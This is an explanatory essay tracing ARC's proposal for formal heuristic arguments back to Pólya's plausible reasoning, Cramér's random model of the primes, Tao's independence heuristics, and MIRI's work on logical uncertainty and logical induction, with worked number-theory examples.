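# Where ARC's heuristic arguments come from: plausible reasoning in mathematics, random models of the primes, and logical uncertainty

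## Believing mathematical claims before they are proved

A heuristic argument supports a mathematical claim, or an estimate of a mathematical quantity, without proving it. Mathematicians often use such arguments to decide which conjectures to believe. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI systems with human intentions, proposed developing a formal theory of heuristic arguments, much as logicians had done for proof. The proposal draws on two older bodies of work: number theorists' common practice of reasoning about the primes as if they were randomly distributed, and attempts to assign probabilities to logical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

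Mathematicians hold firm opinions about unproved statements. The standard example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. It was still unproved in early December 2026, when *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) used it as a test case. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, describes his colleagues as extremely confident of it, and considerably less sure that factorising large integers is hard. He gave the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how regularly the primes thin out, at least a 90% chance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several automated checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician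 just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis was already true in 2023, so it isn't obvious what a probability below 100% measured.

Ordinary probability theory is little help here. It gives every logical truth probability 1, and it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable statement probability 0, however long the shortest proof is. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It does little harm when the uncertainty is about dice or the weather, but in mathematics it leaves nothing to be uncertain about, except perhaps statements that the axioms cannot settle. Corfield (2001) concluded that a Bayesian account of mathematical reasoning has to drop this requirement.

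Gowers gives a small example of reasoning without omniscience. He took five consecutive digits of 2^1200, starting at the 201st, added them to 1,000,000 and got 1,006,441. Before checking whether this number was prime, he put the probability at 7%, because about 7% of the integers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime. It turned out to be prime. The estimate was sensible because nothing about how he chose the number seemed to favour or avoid primes, and because checking takes work. If he had used the last five digits of 2^1200 instead, the number would have been even, and anyone who noticed this would have lowered the estimate to zero.

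### Pólya's rules

The mathematician George Pólya's two-volume *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) is about how people reason before they have a proof. "You have to guess a mathematical theorem before you prove it," he wrote in the preface (reproduced in Cut the Knot's *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*). His basic pattern (quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*) has two premises: A implies B, and B is true. Nothing about A follows deductively, but Pólya concludes that A has become more credible.

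One of his examples comes from Leonhard Euler, and *Is it plausible?* (Mazur, 2012) works through it. Euler conjectured that every number of the form 8n + 3 is a square plus twice a prime, as in 11 = 1 + 2·5, 19 = 9 + 2·5 and 27 = 1 + 2·13. He could show that if this is true, every number is a sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). He believed the second statement but could not prove it, and his belief in it made the first more plausible to him. Gauss proved the second statement in 1796, but the first was still open when Mazur wrote.

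How far the credibility of A rises depends on how surprising B was. If B was very improbable in itself, Pólya held, its truth makes A very much more credible; if B was quite probable anyway, A becomes just a little more credible. Bayes' rule delivers both. By definition P(A|B) = P(A and B)/P(B), and when A implies B, "A and B" is the same event as A. So

P(A|B) = P(A) / P(B).

Since P(B) is at most 1, confirming B can never lower the probability of A, and the smaller P(B) was, the more the probability of A rises. Suppose a mathematician starts with P(A) = 0.3. If she gave B a probability of 0.6, verifying B raises P(A) to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If she gave B only 0.4, verifying it raises P(A) to 0.75. She could not have given B less than 0.3, because B holds whenever A does.

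Gowers writes the same formula in a way that shows that B's support for A depends on how easily B could have "just happened". B can come true along with A, or it can come true although A is false, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B|not A)·P(not A). In the numbers above, the chance of B holding without A is about 43% in the first case and 14% in the second.

The algebra is trivial, but a logically omniscient reasoner couldn't use it, because for her every term is 0 or 1 and no probability changes. The formula is useful only to someone who knows that A implies B but doesn't yet know whether B is true. Such a person respects some logical relations and is unaware of others, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify which ones she should have noticed.

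Pólya specified only the direction in which credence should move, not the amount. According to Corfield, the physicist Edwin Jaynes later showed that one of Pólya's main reasons for avoiding numbers was wrong. Gowers calls the reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian", since mathematicians mostly work with grades like "almost certainly" and turn them into percentages only when pressed. Real cases also don't always fit the pattern. Mazur points out that when B is a special case of A, and the proof of B plainly breaks down in general, proving B may leave A no more plausible or even less so. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the mathematician has also learned something about why B is true, which can outweigh the support that B itself gives A.

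### Why counts persuade more than checks

Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. The philosopher Alan Baker argued that this should add little confidence in the conjecture, partly because any range a computer can reach is tiny compared with the integers it leaves out. Gowers accepts this argument only where there is reason to suspect that small numbers are unrepresentative. He uses Pólya's second rule to explain why such checks add little. Let A be the conjecture and let B be the statement that 10,000,000 is a sum of two odd primes. There are more than 600,000 primes below ten million, so some pair would very probably add up to it even if the conjecture failed somewhere else. P(B|not A) is therefore close to 1, and checking B barely changes the probability of A.

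Tables of how many ways each even number splits into two primes are much stronger evidence. The rough hypothesis is that the primes behave like a random set, apart from obvious constraints such as not being even. It predicts approximately how many ways there should be. If n is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3, then n − p is never a multiple of 3, which makes it more likely to be prime. If n leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, then n − p is a multiple of 3 whenever p also leaves remainder 1, as about half of all primes do. So multiples of 3 should have about twice as many representations on average. The effect is visible even among small numbers. For example, 96 is a sum of two primes in seven ways and 98 in three. Similar corrections for other small factors give a formula, and Gowers reports that the tables match it remarkably well.

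A match like that would be very hard to explain if R were badly wrong, so by Pólya's first rule R becomes much more credible. R also predicts the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) below a given bound, which is a test unrelated to Goldbach, and the counts agree with that too. If R holds, the probabilities that individual large even numbers fail to be a sum of two primes have a tiny sum, and computers have already checked the small even numbers.

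Gowers himself raises an apparent problem with this. If R more or less implies Goldbach's conjecture, then R cannot be more probable than the conjecture, so it is unclear how R could raise anyone's confidence in it. His answer is that the mathematician hadn't previously seen the connection. Once she sees that a well-supported R makes the conjecture nearly inevitable, her confidence in the conjecture has to rise to match. An omniscient reasoner would have taken the connection into account from the start. The best evidence for Goldbach's conjecture therefore depends on learning a logical relation, which the standard theory does not allow for.

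Bayes' rule updates probabilities but does not supply the initial ones. Gowers tries to fill this gap with the principle that surprising mathematical facts have reasons. ARC wants a procedure that produces the initial probabilities.

### ARC's heuristic estimator

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start with a default estimate for two quantities X and Y that have no known relation. They estimate E[XY], the expected value of the product, as E[X]E[Y]. For events, they estimate P(A and B) as P(A)P(B). They call this default the presumption of independence. It is defeasible, meaning that a further valid consideration can overturn it.

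One of their illustrations is a small logic circuit that takes three random bits. Its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Working gate by gate and presuming independence throughout gives each earlier gate a 3/8 probability of outputting 1. The last gate's probability is then 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25. The two earlier gates share an input, and pointing this out gives a reason to revise the estimate.

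Christiano and colleagues explain what a formal theory of such reasoning would look like by comparing it with proof checking. A proof checker is an efficient program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of heuristic arguments, and returns a probability. More generally, it takes an expression X for a real number, with arguments π1, …, πn, and returns a best guess Ẽ(X, π1, …, πn). It must return a guess even when given no arguments. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument doesn't settle the question, so the estimator needs a set of arguments where a checker needs only one proof. Suppose π1 proves that a circuit outputs 1 exactly when k apparently unrelated, unbiased bits are all 1. The estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should then be about 2^(−k). If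 π2 proves that two of those bits are almost always equal, the estimate should double.

Almost any program could meet that bare description, so the paper adds six properties that a good estimator should have.

1. The estimate of a constant c is c, whatever the arguments.
2. Estimates are linear: Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y), given the same arguments on both sides.
3. Estimates respect proofs. For any proof that X ≥ 0 there is a corresponding heuristic argument, and whenever that argument is in the set, the estimate of X is at least 0.
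4. An argument irrelevant to X leaves the estimate of X alone.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
6. If the arguments give no reason to think X and Y related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

The fourth and sixth are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think". Even the simplest of the others rules out some estimators. For example, one estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best ones. If A and B are each 0 or 1, and their definitions are so complicated that nothing more can be proved about them, this estimator gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). The four quantities always sum to 1, but the estimates sum to 2.

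Because of the third property, the estimator doesn't have to be logically omniscient. A proof constrains the estimate only once someone has included it among the arguments, so the estimate may not reflect a theorem until then. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

They did not require every new valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that requirement is tempting. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. If B and C were fair coin flips, this would happen one time in four, but the update would still reduce the mean squared error from 3 to 2. Someone who chooses arguments in order to mislead can make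 the estimate much worse than chance would.

ARC most wants an estimator to recognise arguments like the heuristic one for the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Mathematicians are a long way from proving this. In September 2026 the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026). A good estimator, given the heuristic argument, should still return a probability near 1, and should lower it only if another argument undermines the independence assumption.

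Prime numbers are a test bed, but ARC's main interest is neural networks. A network's output follows from its weights as strictly as a theorem follows from axioms, but Christiano and colleagues expect formal proof to be impossible for many of the questions in modern machine learning. They hope heuristic arguments can explain a network's behavior where proof cannot.

There is little evidence that Pólya directly influenced this programme. The 2022 paper's bibliography does not list him. His rules are mostly for weighing evidence from consequences that someone has checked, and Christiano and colleagues distinguish belief based on checking special cases from the kind of argument they want to formalise. Mazur draws a similar distinction in his notes on Pólya, between "reasoning from consequence" and "reasoning from randomness", and observes that either can support Euler's conjecture about 8n +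 3.

The second way is to estimate how many squares should work, without testing any. A number of that form near one million has about 500 odd squares below it. Subtracting any of them and halving the result gives an odd number below 500,000, and about one in six odd numbers of that size is prime. If numbers produced this way are prime as often as other odd numbers of that size, about 80 of the 500 squares should work, and the chance that none does is negligible.

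## Random models of the primes and Tao's two heuristics

The estimate of 80 squares treats primality as random, although whether a given number is prime is fixed. In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér turned this approach into an explicit model. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln x of the integers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Cramér's model is a random set that contains each integer x from 3 upwards independently with probability 1/ln x.

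Cramér wanted to know how long the gaps between primes can get. *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* (Pintz, 2007) recounts his proof that, with probability 1, the longest gaps in the random set near x are about (ln x)² long. He then conjectured the same for the primes. This assumes that whatever is very probable for the random set is true of the primes, which *Goldbach a curious conjecture* (2019), a blog post, calls "interesting nonsense". The assumption can't be right in general, because about half the members of the random set are even, so the model suits only some questions.

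### Counting twin primes

We can estimate the number of twin prime pairs below N = 1,000,000 from the chance that a random integer x below N is prime, which is roughly 1/ln N. The chance for x + 2 is the same. If the two events are independent, x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/ln²N, which gives N/ln²N pairs. Since ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8, the estimate is 5,239, while the true number is 8,169.

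Part of the shortfall comes from divisibility by small primes. Both x and x + 2 are odd half the time, but independence would give a quarter, so the estimate should double. Both avoid multiples of 3 only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate should also be multiplied by 3/4. For an odd prime p the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and quickly approaches 1 as p grows. The product of all the factors, including the 2, is about 1.3203. Number theorists write it as 2C₂, where C₂ = 0.660… is the twin prime constant. This is the correction of "about 30%" that Christiano and colleagues mention, and it raises the estimate to 6,917.

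The rest of the shortfall arises because 1/ln N is the density of primes near N, and smaller numbers are prime more often. Adding up the local densities gives 2C₂ times the integral of 1/ln²t from 2 to N, or 8,248, which is 1% too high. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had conjectured the same asymptotic count in the 1920s by a quite different method. The fit improves for larger N. *Heuristic Reasoning in the Theory of Numbers* (Pólya, 1959) gives a count that D. H. Lehmer and his wife made by machine up to 30 million.

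| Twin prime pairs | Below 1,000,000 | Below 30,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| N/ln²N | 5,239 | 101,209 |
| 2C₂N/ln²N | 6,917 | 133,629 |
| Hardy–Littlewood integral | 8,248 | 152,790 |
| True count | 8,169 | 152,892 |

The only pair of primes of the form (x, x + 1) is (2, 3), because one of the two numbers is always even. Yet the crude argument again gives an estimate of N/ln²N, and infinitely many pairs with probability 1. The corrected calculation gives 0, because its factor for the prime 2 is 0. Christiano and colleagues use this case to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The probability of 1 accounts for how the count might vary by chance if the assumptions hold, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a reason why they fail.

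Nobody has found such a reason for twin primes, or proved that there are infinitely many of them. The heuristic value for the smallest gap between primes that occurs infinitely often is 2, while the proved upper bound is 186. That bound was the third record within a week, 凤凰网 reported, after the previous bound of 246 had stood for twelve years.

### Where independence misleads

Pólya's 1959 paper includes one case where assuming independence works well and another where it fails. For even d, he compared the number of primes p for which p + d is also prime with the number for which p + 2 is. If an odd prime q divides d, then x + d is a multiple of q only when x is, so x and x + d are more likely than x and x + 2 to both be free of the factor q. Multiplying the probabilities for different q as if they were independent, Pólya predicted that the ratio is the product of (q − 1)/(q − 2) over the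 odd primes q dividing d. For d = 6 this gives 2, and the Lehmers' tables gave 304,867/152,892, or 1.994. The prediction was within 0.4% for every even d up to 70.

He then tried the same reasoning on a question with a known answer, the density of the primes themselves. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p fails to divide a random number with probability 1 − 1/p. If these events were independent, the density of primes near x would be the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes below x. Franz Mertens proved that this product is about 0.56/ln x. Near 1,000,000 it is 4.1%, while the true density is 7.2%.

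The events are not independent because any composite number x has a prime factor no larger than √x. If no prime up to √x divides x, then no larger prime below x does either. But stopping the product at √x gives 1.12/ln x, or 8.1%, which is too high. Pólya got the right answer by stopping at x^0.56 instead, and admitted that he had no idea why this worked. He compared himself to a physicist adjusting a theory to fit the facts. His ratios were right because both counts involve the same cut-off, so the error cancels.

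Christiano and colleagues use the product over all primes below x to derive the prime number theorem heuristically, and they get 1/ln x. They treat the formula as a recurrence, in which the density at x depends on the density of smaller primes, which the formula also supplies. If f(x) is the density, this gives f′/f = −f/x, whose solutions are 1/(ln x + constant). So the recurrence has the right solution, although the actual primes violate the equation behind it by a factor of almost 2. Their derivation does not mention Mertens' theorem. Adding it as a further argument could lower the estimate to 0.56/ln x, making a correct estimate worse even though the theorem is valid.

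Pólya's paper may have reached ARC at second hand. Pintz follows Pólya in correcting the twin prime count, and the 2022 paper cites Pintz.

Pintz focuses on two subtler failures. Before 1985, number theorists knew that Cramér's model gets divisibility by small primes wrong, but generally trusted it for counting primes in intervals. Under the model, for any fixed λ above 2, the number of primes in an interval that starts at x and has length (ln x)^λ should be close to the interval's length divided by ln x. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this is false. However large λ is, there are arbitrarily large x for which the interval contains more primes than expected by a fixed factor, and others for which it contains fewer by a fixed factor.

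The cause is again small primes. Let P be the product of all primes up to some bound z, and call a number a survivor if none of those primes divides it. Adding a multiple of P to a number doesn't change which of those primes divide it, so the survivors just above any multiple of P form the same pattern as the survivors just above 0. In 1937 A. A. Buchstab worked out how many survivors there are in a short stretch above 0. The count is the average multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of the stretch and is sometimes above 1 and sometimes below. The same excess or deficit recurs above every multiple of P, and since all primes larger than z are survivors, the primes in these stretches show it too, on average.

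Andrew Granville repaired the model by striking out every number with a small prime factor and then choosing randomly among the rest, with higher probabilities to compensate. The repaired model predicts Maier's irregularities. Pintz remarks that mathematicians could have discovered them this way decades earlier. This is good evidence that a random model with the right structure can predict things people don't already know.

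The other failure has no such repair. The logarithms of the primes up to x add up to roughly x. In Cramér's model, the typical error in this estimate is about √(x ln x). But Cramér had proved in 1920, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that for the real primes the error averages no more than a constant times √x. If the hypothesis had been false, the errors would sometimes have been much larger than the model allows, so the model was wrong either way. Now that Alpöge has proved the hypothesis, we know that the primes are more regular than the random set. The model was still right about the hypothesis itself, which requires only that the error never grow much faster than √x.

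Pintz proved that choosing independently from any set of candidates that contains all the primes produces too much variation, unless the set is barely larger than the set of primes. A better model therefore needs dependence between integers. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, choose a random remainder for each prime up to a certain bound and delete all integers that leave that remainder when divided by the prime, so each choice removes many integers at once. They use the remaining integers to estimate upper and lower bounds for the longest prime gaps, which was Cramér's original question. Independent choices may work better for twin primes. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, reports computations in which Cramér's model, with Hardy and Littlewood's corrections, fits twin primes better than it fits the primes.

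### Fermat's last theorem and Euler's quartic

Random models also apply to equations. According to Fermat's last theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. In 1971 Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam replaced the perfect nth powers with a random set of similar density and proved that the analogue of the theorem is true with probability 1.

Christiano and colleagues go through a version of this argument. Fix a and look for a solution with b ≤ a. The sum aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range containing aⁿ integers. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a of them are nth powers. If the two sets are unrelated, the expected number of integers in both is

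a × (2^(1/n) − 1)a / aⁿ = (2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2).

Summing this over all a gives a finite total for n ≥ 4. The resulting probability that at least one solution exists is 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all larger n together.

The estimate for n = 4 changes as more facts are included. Checking a = 6 by hand and finding no solution lowers it to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so only solutions without a common factor need counting, which lowers it to 1.4%. Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%. Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. A solution remains unlikely after all these corrections, and a modest amount of further checking would lower the chance to about 0.01%. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s,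 as Plus Maths recounts, so the heuristic was right for n ≥ 4.

For n = 3 the heuristic was wrong. The terms shrink only like 1/a, so their sum grows without limit, though very slowly, and the estimated probability of a solution is 1. The expected number of solutions is about three for a and b up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. An algebraic formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one that is not just a multiple of it. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. The heuristic failed because it treated different values of a as independent. Noticing the formula is far easier than proving Fermat's last theorem, but the formula is hardly obvious.

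A similar estimate got a different equation right. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. There are about N³ triples of numbers of size N, and a number of size N⁴ is a fourth power with probability of order 1/N³. So each doubling of N should add roughly the same small number of solutions, just as for Fermat's cubes. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

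95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Counting alone does not distinguish these two equations. Christiano and colleagues regard the reversal for cubes as exceptional and think the naive heuristic is usually correct when it predicts a very small number of solutions. They give no count of cases to support this.

### Tao's two heuristics

The mathematician Terence Tao stated the rules behind such arguments in a 2012 blog post, *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*. His basic heuristic is to expect events to behave as if they were independent when there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. His advanced heuristic applies when events have some obvious correlation but no other suspected correlations. It is to expect them to behave as if they were independent once the data causing the obvious correlation are given.

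The basic heuristic gives N/ln²N for twin primes. The advanced one multiplies this by 1.32 because it accounts for the correlation caused by the remainders of x on division by small primes. Both heuristics depend on what someone finds obvious or suspects, so they supported the wrong answer for n = 3 until someone knew the formula for cubes.

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It predicts that, for any fixed δ > 0, the product of the distinct primes dividing a, b or c is below c^(1−δ) in only finitely many cases. Roughly N^(1−δ) triples of numbers of size N have so small a product, and a + b happens to equal c with probability about 1/N. That leaves about N^(−δ) expected cases at size N, and the total over N = 2, 4, 8 and so on is finite. When Tao wrote, Shinichi Mochizuki had just released several hundred pages claiming a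 proof, and Tao thought it far too early to judge them.

ARC adopts both of Tao's heuristics unchanged. Christiano and colleagues credit him with stating the presumption of independence in essentially the form they use, and they want to fit his rules into a general formal framework. Tao's rules rely on what a person finds obvious, whereas a heuristic estimator would rely on the arguments in its input.

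Tao has also studied structure and randomness more rigorously. In 2004 he and Ben Green proved that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, which are sequences with a constant step (the paper is listed in The Prime Pages' *Reference Database*). *From Szemerédi/Selberg to Green/Tao* (Skau, 2013) gives an example with 23 primes, starting at 56,211,383,760,397 and rising by 44,546,738,095,860 each time. Cramér's model had predicted the theorem, because the expected number of progressions of any given length grows without limit.

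A proof could not presume independence. Endre Szemerédi had shown that any set containing a fixed positive fraction of the integers has progressions of every length, but the primes thin out too much for his theorem to apply. Green and Tao placed the primes inside a larger set of numbers with few small prime factors. The primes are a positive fraction of this set, and they proved that the set is random enough for their purpose. They then split a function representing the primes into two parts. One part is structured and behaves like a dense set, so Szemerédi's theorem supplies progressions. The other part is random in the sense that it contributes almost nothing to the count of progressions, which they also proved.

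The advanced heuristic similarly sets aside the known structure and treats the rest as noise, but it only presumes that the rest is harmless. The 2022 paper cites Tao's blog post but not the Green–Tao theorem or the work around it, so the resemblance is in the ideas.

### Why ARC wants more than random models

Christiano and colleagues consider random models the closest existing thing to a formalisation of heuristic argument, but are dissatisfied with them. Each model covers a narrow range of questions, and they would like to derive Cramér's model from simpler principles instead of adding it to a long list of axioms. The list may not need to be so long within number theory, since the Bateman–Horn conjecture, a single statement about prime values of polynomials, implies the prime number theorem, the Green–Tao theorem and the twin prime conjecture (Aletheia-Zomlefer, Fukshansky and Garcia,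 2020). However, it is itself a conjecture about primes and doesn't help with other subjects.

They also object that people decide informally when a model applies. The usual advice is to trust Cramér's model on "global" questions. Maier's theorem shows that such advice can be unreliable, and Pintz's second failure concerns a clearly global question.

Christiano and colleagues point out in a footnote that an argument could reach any conclusion at all if it could correct the random model by proving some property of the primes and then treating the primes as a random set with that property. For example, the primes have the property "either no two members differ by 2, or no member above 2 is even", because the second half is true of them. But below 1,000,000 Cramér's random set has about 39,000 even members on average and only about 6,200 pairs that differ by 2, so it is very unlikely to avoid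 all the pairs and far less likely to avoid all the even numbers. A random set with this property would therefore almost certainly contain no twin primes. Conditioning on the second half alone, which is a stronger statement, gives a sensible correction. A formal theory has to distinguish the two cases, but the advanced heuristic leaves that to judgment.

Many heuristic arguments have nothing to do with random sets of integers. One of ARC's examples is whether SHA-256, a function that scrambles data into 256 bits, maps any 256-bit input to all zeros. If the inputs to each step of the computation are independent, every output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each of the 2^256 inputs then has a 2^(−256) chance of giving all zeros, and the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. In another example, 15 balls start on the left half of a pool table and move without friction.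 If we treat their positions and velocities as independent, each ball is about equally likely to be on either half after 20 seconds. ARC claims that no random surrogate captures these arguments. This is a little too strong for SHA-256, since cryptographers often model such functions as random ones. That model also gives 63%, but it assumes the randomness that ARC's argument derives from the steps of the computation.

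To see how widely the presumption of independence applies, Christiano and colleagues sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, and that an expert could do so for more than 90%. Cramér's model justified about 30%, and the kind of counting used for Fermat's equation about 6%. They warn against taking the figures too seriously, because without a formal standard they could not rule out their own bias or tell how often equally convincing arguments exist for false conclusions.

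The survey also measured only whether an argument could be found, not whether its conclusion was true, which nobody could check while the problems were open. That is changing, because AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems in recent months, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). A fairer test would record the heuristic verdicts for the remaining problems before anyone solves them.

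## Logical uncertainty, logical induction and ARC's objection

When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, some people became more confident of the twin prime conjecture. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write that they were tempted to become more confident too, and ask how much more confident they should have become. Cramér's model can't be used to answer this, because it already gives the conjecture probability 1. Garrabrant and his co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their subject is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a claim is true when logic already determines the answer but nobody has worked it out. They cite Pólya, whom ARC does not cite, as one of the first to study plausible reasoning in mathematics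 explicitly.

### Probabilities for every sentence

ARC cites several earlier attempts to give a probability to every sentence of a formal language. Much of this work goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman, who in 1964 required the probabilities to be coherent: theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and the usual laws hold in between. He also linked general claims to their instances. The probability that every number has some property must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. (ARC's own reference is to a 2004 article by Gaifman on reasoning with limited resources.)

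*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) shows how Gaifman's condition helps a reasoner become confident of a general claim from its instances. Let A be a general claim and Bₙ the statement that its first n instances hold. Since A implies Bₙ, Pólya's pattern applies and P(A|Bₙ) = P(A)/P(Bₙ). Gaifman's condition makes P(Bₙ) fall towards P(A) as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1, provided that P(A) is above 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore also require a positive probability for every sentence that holds in at least one suitably well-behaved interpretation. They prove that probabilities meeting both conditions exist, and that a reasoner needs both to become confident of every such general claim from its instances.

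These conditions are too strong for plain arithmetic. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a finite calculation proves it for each even number, so a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms gives every instance probability 1. Every finite set of instances then has probability 1 too, and by Gaifman's condition so does the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, a finite calculation shows that some even number is a counterexample, so the conjecture has probability 0. A reasoner could therefore meet the conditions only by already knowing whether the conjecture is true. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no program can even approximate Hutter and colleagues' probabilities.

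Demski's 2012 proposal gives up Gaifman's condition. It builds a theory by picking sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the theory. A program can approximate these probabilities, but it can't compute how close its approximations are, because no program can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent.

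Christiano worked on the same problem eight years before ARC's paper, in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, which MIRI released as a technical report in 2014. He relaxed coherence so that B must be at least as probable as A only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before anyone finds the proof.

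### A market in sentences

"Logical Induction" uses a market to assign probabilities to sentences. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day, so a price of 75 cents means 75%.

A deductive process supplies the facts by releasing a finite list of theorems each day. Each list includes all the theorems from earlier lists. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

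Traders are programs that take the prices so far as input and place orders. For example, a trader might buy three shares of one sentence at 40 cents and sell two shares of another at 30 cents, at a net cost of 60 cents. Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning those whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

To judge a trader, Garrabrant and colleagues value its cash and shares each day under every assignment of true and false that the theorems released so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. Suppose the deductive process has already shown that a program's output on input 7 can't be both 0 and 1, but the market prices each possibility at 60 cents. A trader that sells one share of each receives $1.20 and will owe at most $1, so it gains at least 20 cents. A trader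 that could keep doing this indefinitely with new programs would exploit the market, but doing it once is not enough. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended ordinary probability theory by arguing that a rational person's odds should never let a bookmaker guarantee himself a profit. A bookmaker can do this to anyone who is ignorant of a theorem he knows, so only the logically omniscient meet the standard. Logical induction weakens the standard by requiring protection only against bookmakers with limited time to think, and by allowing them limited winnings.

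Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm lists the efficient traders and combines them into one trader, which includes more of them each day. Weights and budgets keep the total losses of the bad traders finite, so if any one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

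Such prices exist because the rules require traders' orders to change continuously with prices. One example is the sentence "This sentence's price is below 50 cents", which is true and worth buying at 49 cents but false and worth selling at 50. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, it might trade at every price. If its buy orders have to shrink gradually to zero before it starts selling, there is a price in between at which it doesn't trade.

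### What the market learns

Several theorems follow from the fact that the prices can't be exploited. First, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a simple trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences the axioms leave undecided.

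A logical inductor can also learn theorems faster than the deductive process proves them. If a program can quickly write down a list of theorems, one for each day, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs are enormously long. Critch (2016), one of the inventors, describes this as giving high probability to provable statements much faster than anyone can find the proofs.

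Prices approach the right frequency when no quick program can find a pattern. Let the nth sentence be the claim that the 10ⁿ-th decimal digit of π is a 7. Nobody knows how to compute that digit in the time a trader has on day n, and about a tenth of the digits seem to be 7s, with no pattern a trader could use. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n stayed near 20 cents. A trader could keep selling, and for every 1,000 shares it would take in $200 and pay out about $100 once the deductive process had revealed the digits. It could keep its risk bounded while its profits grew by limiting how many unsettled shares it owed at any time. If the price stayed near 5 cents, it could profit by buying instead. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows. Each sentence's price moves to $0 or $1 later, when the deductive process reaches its digit.

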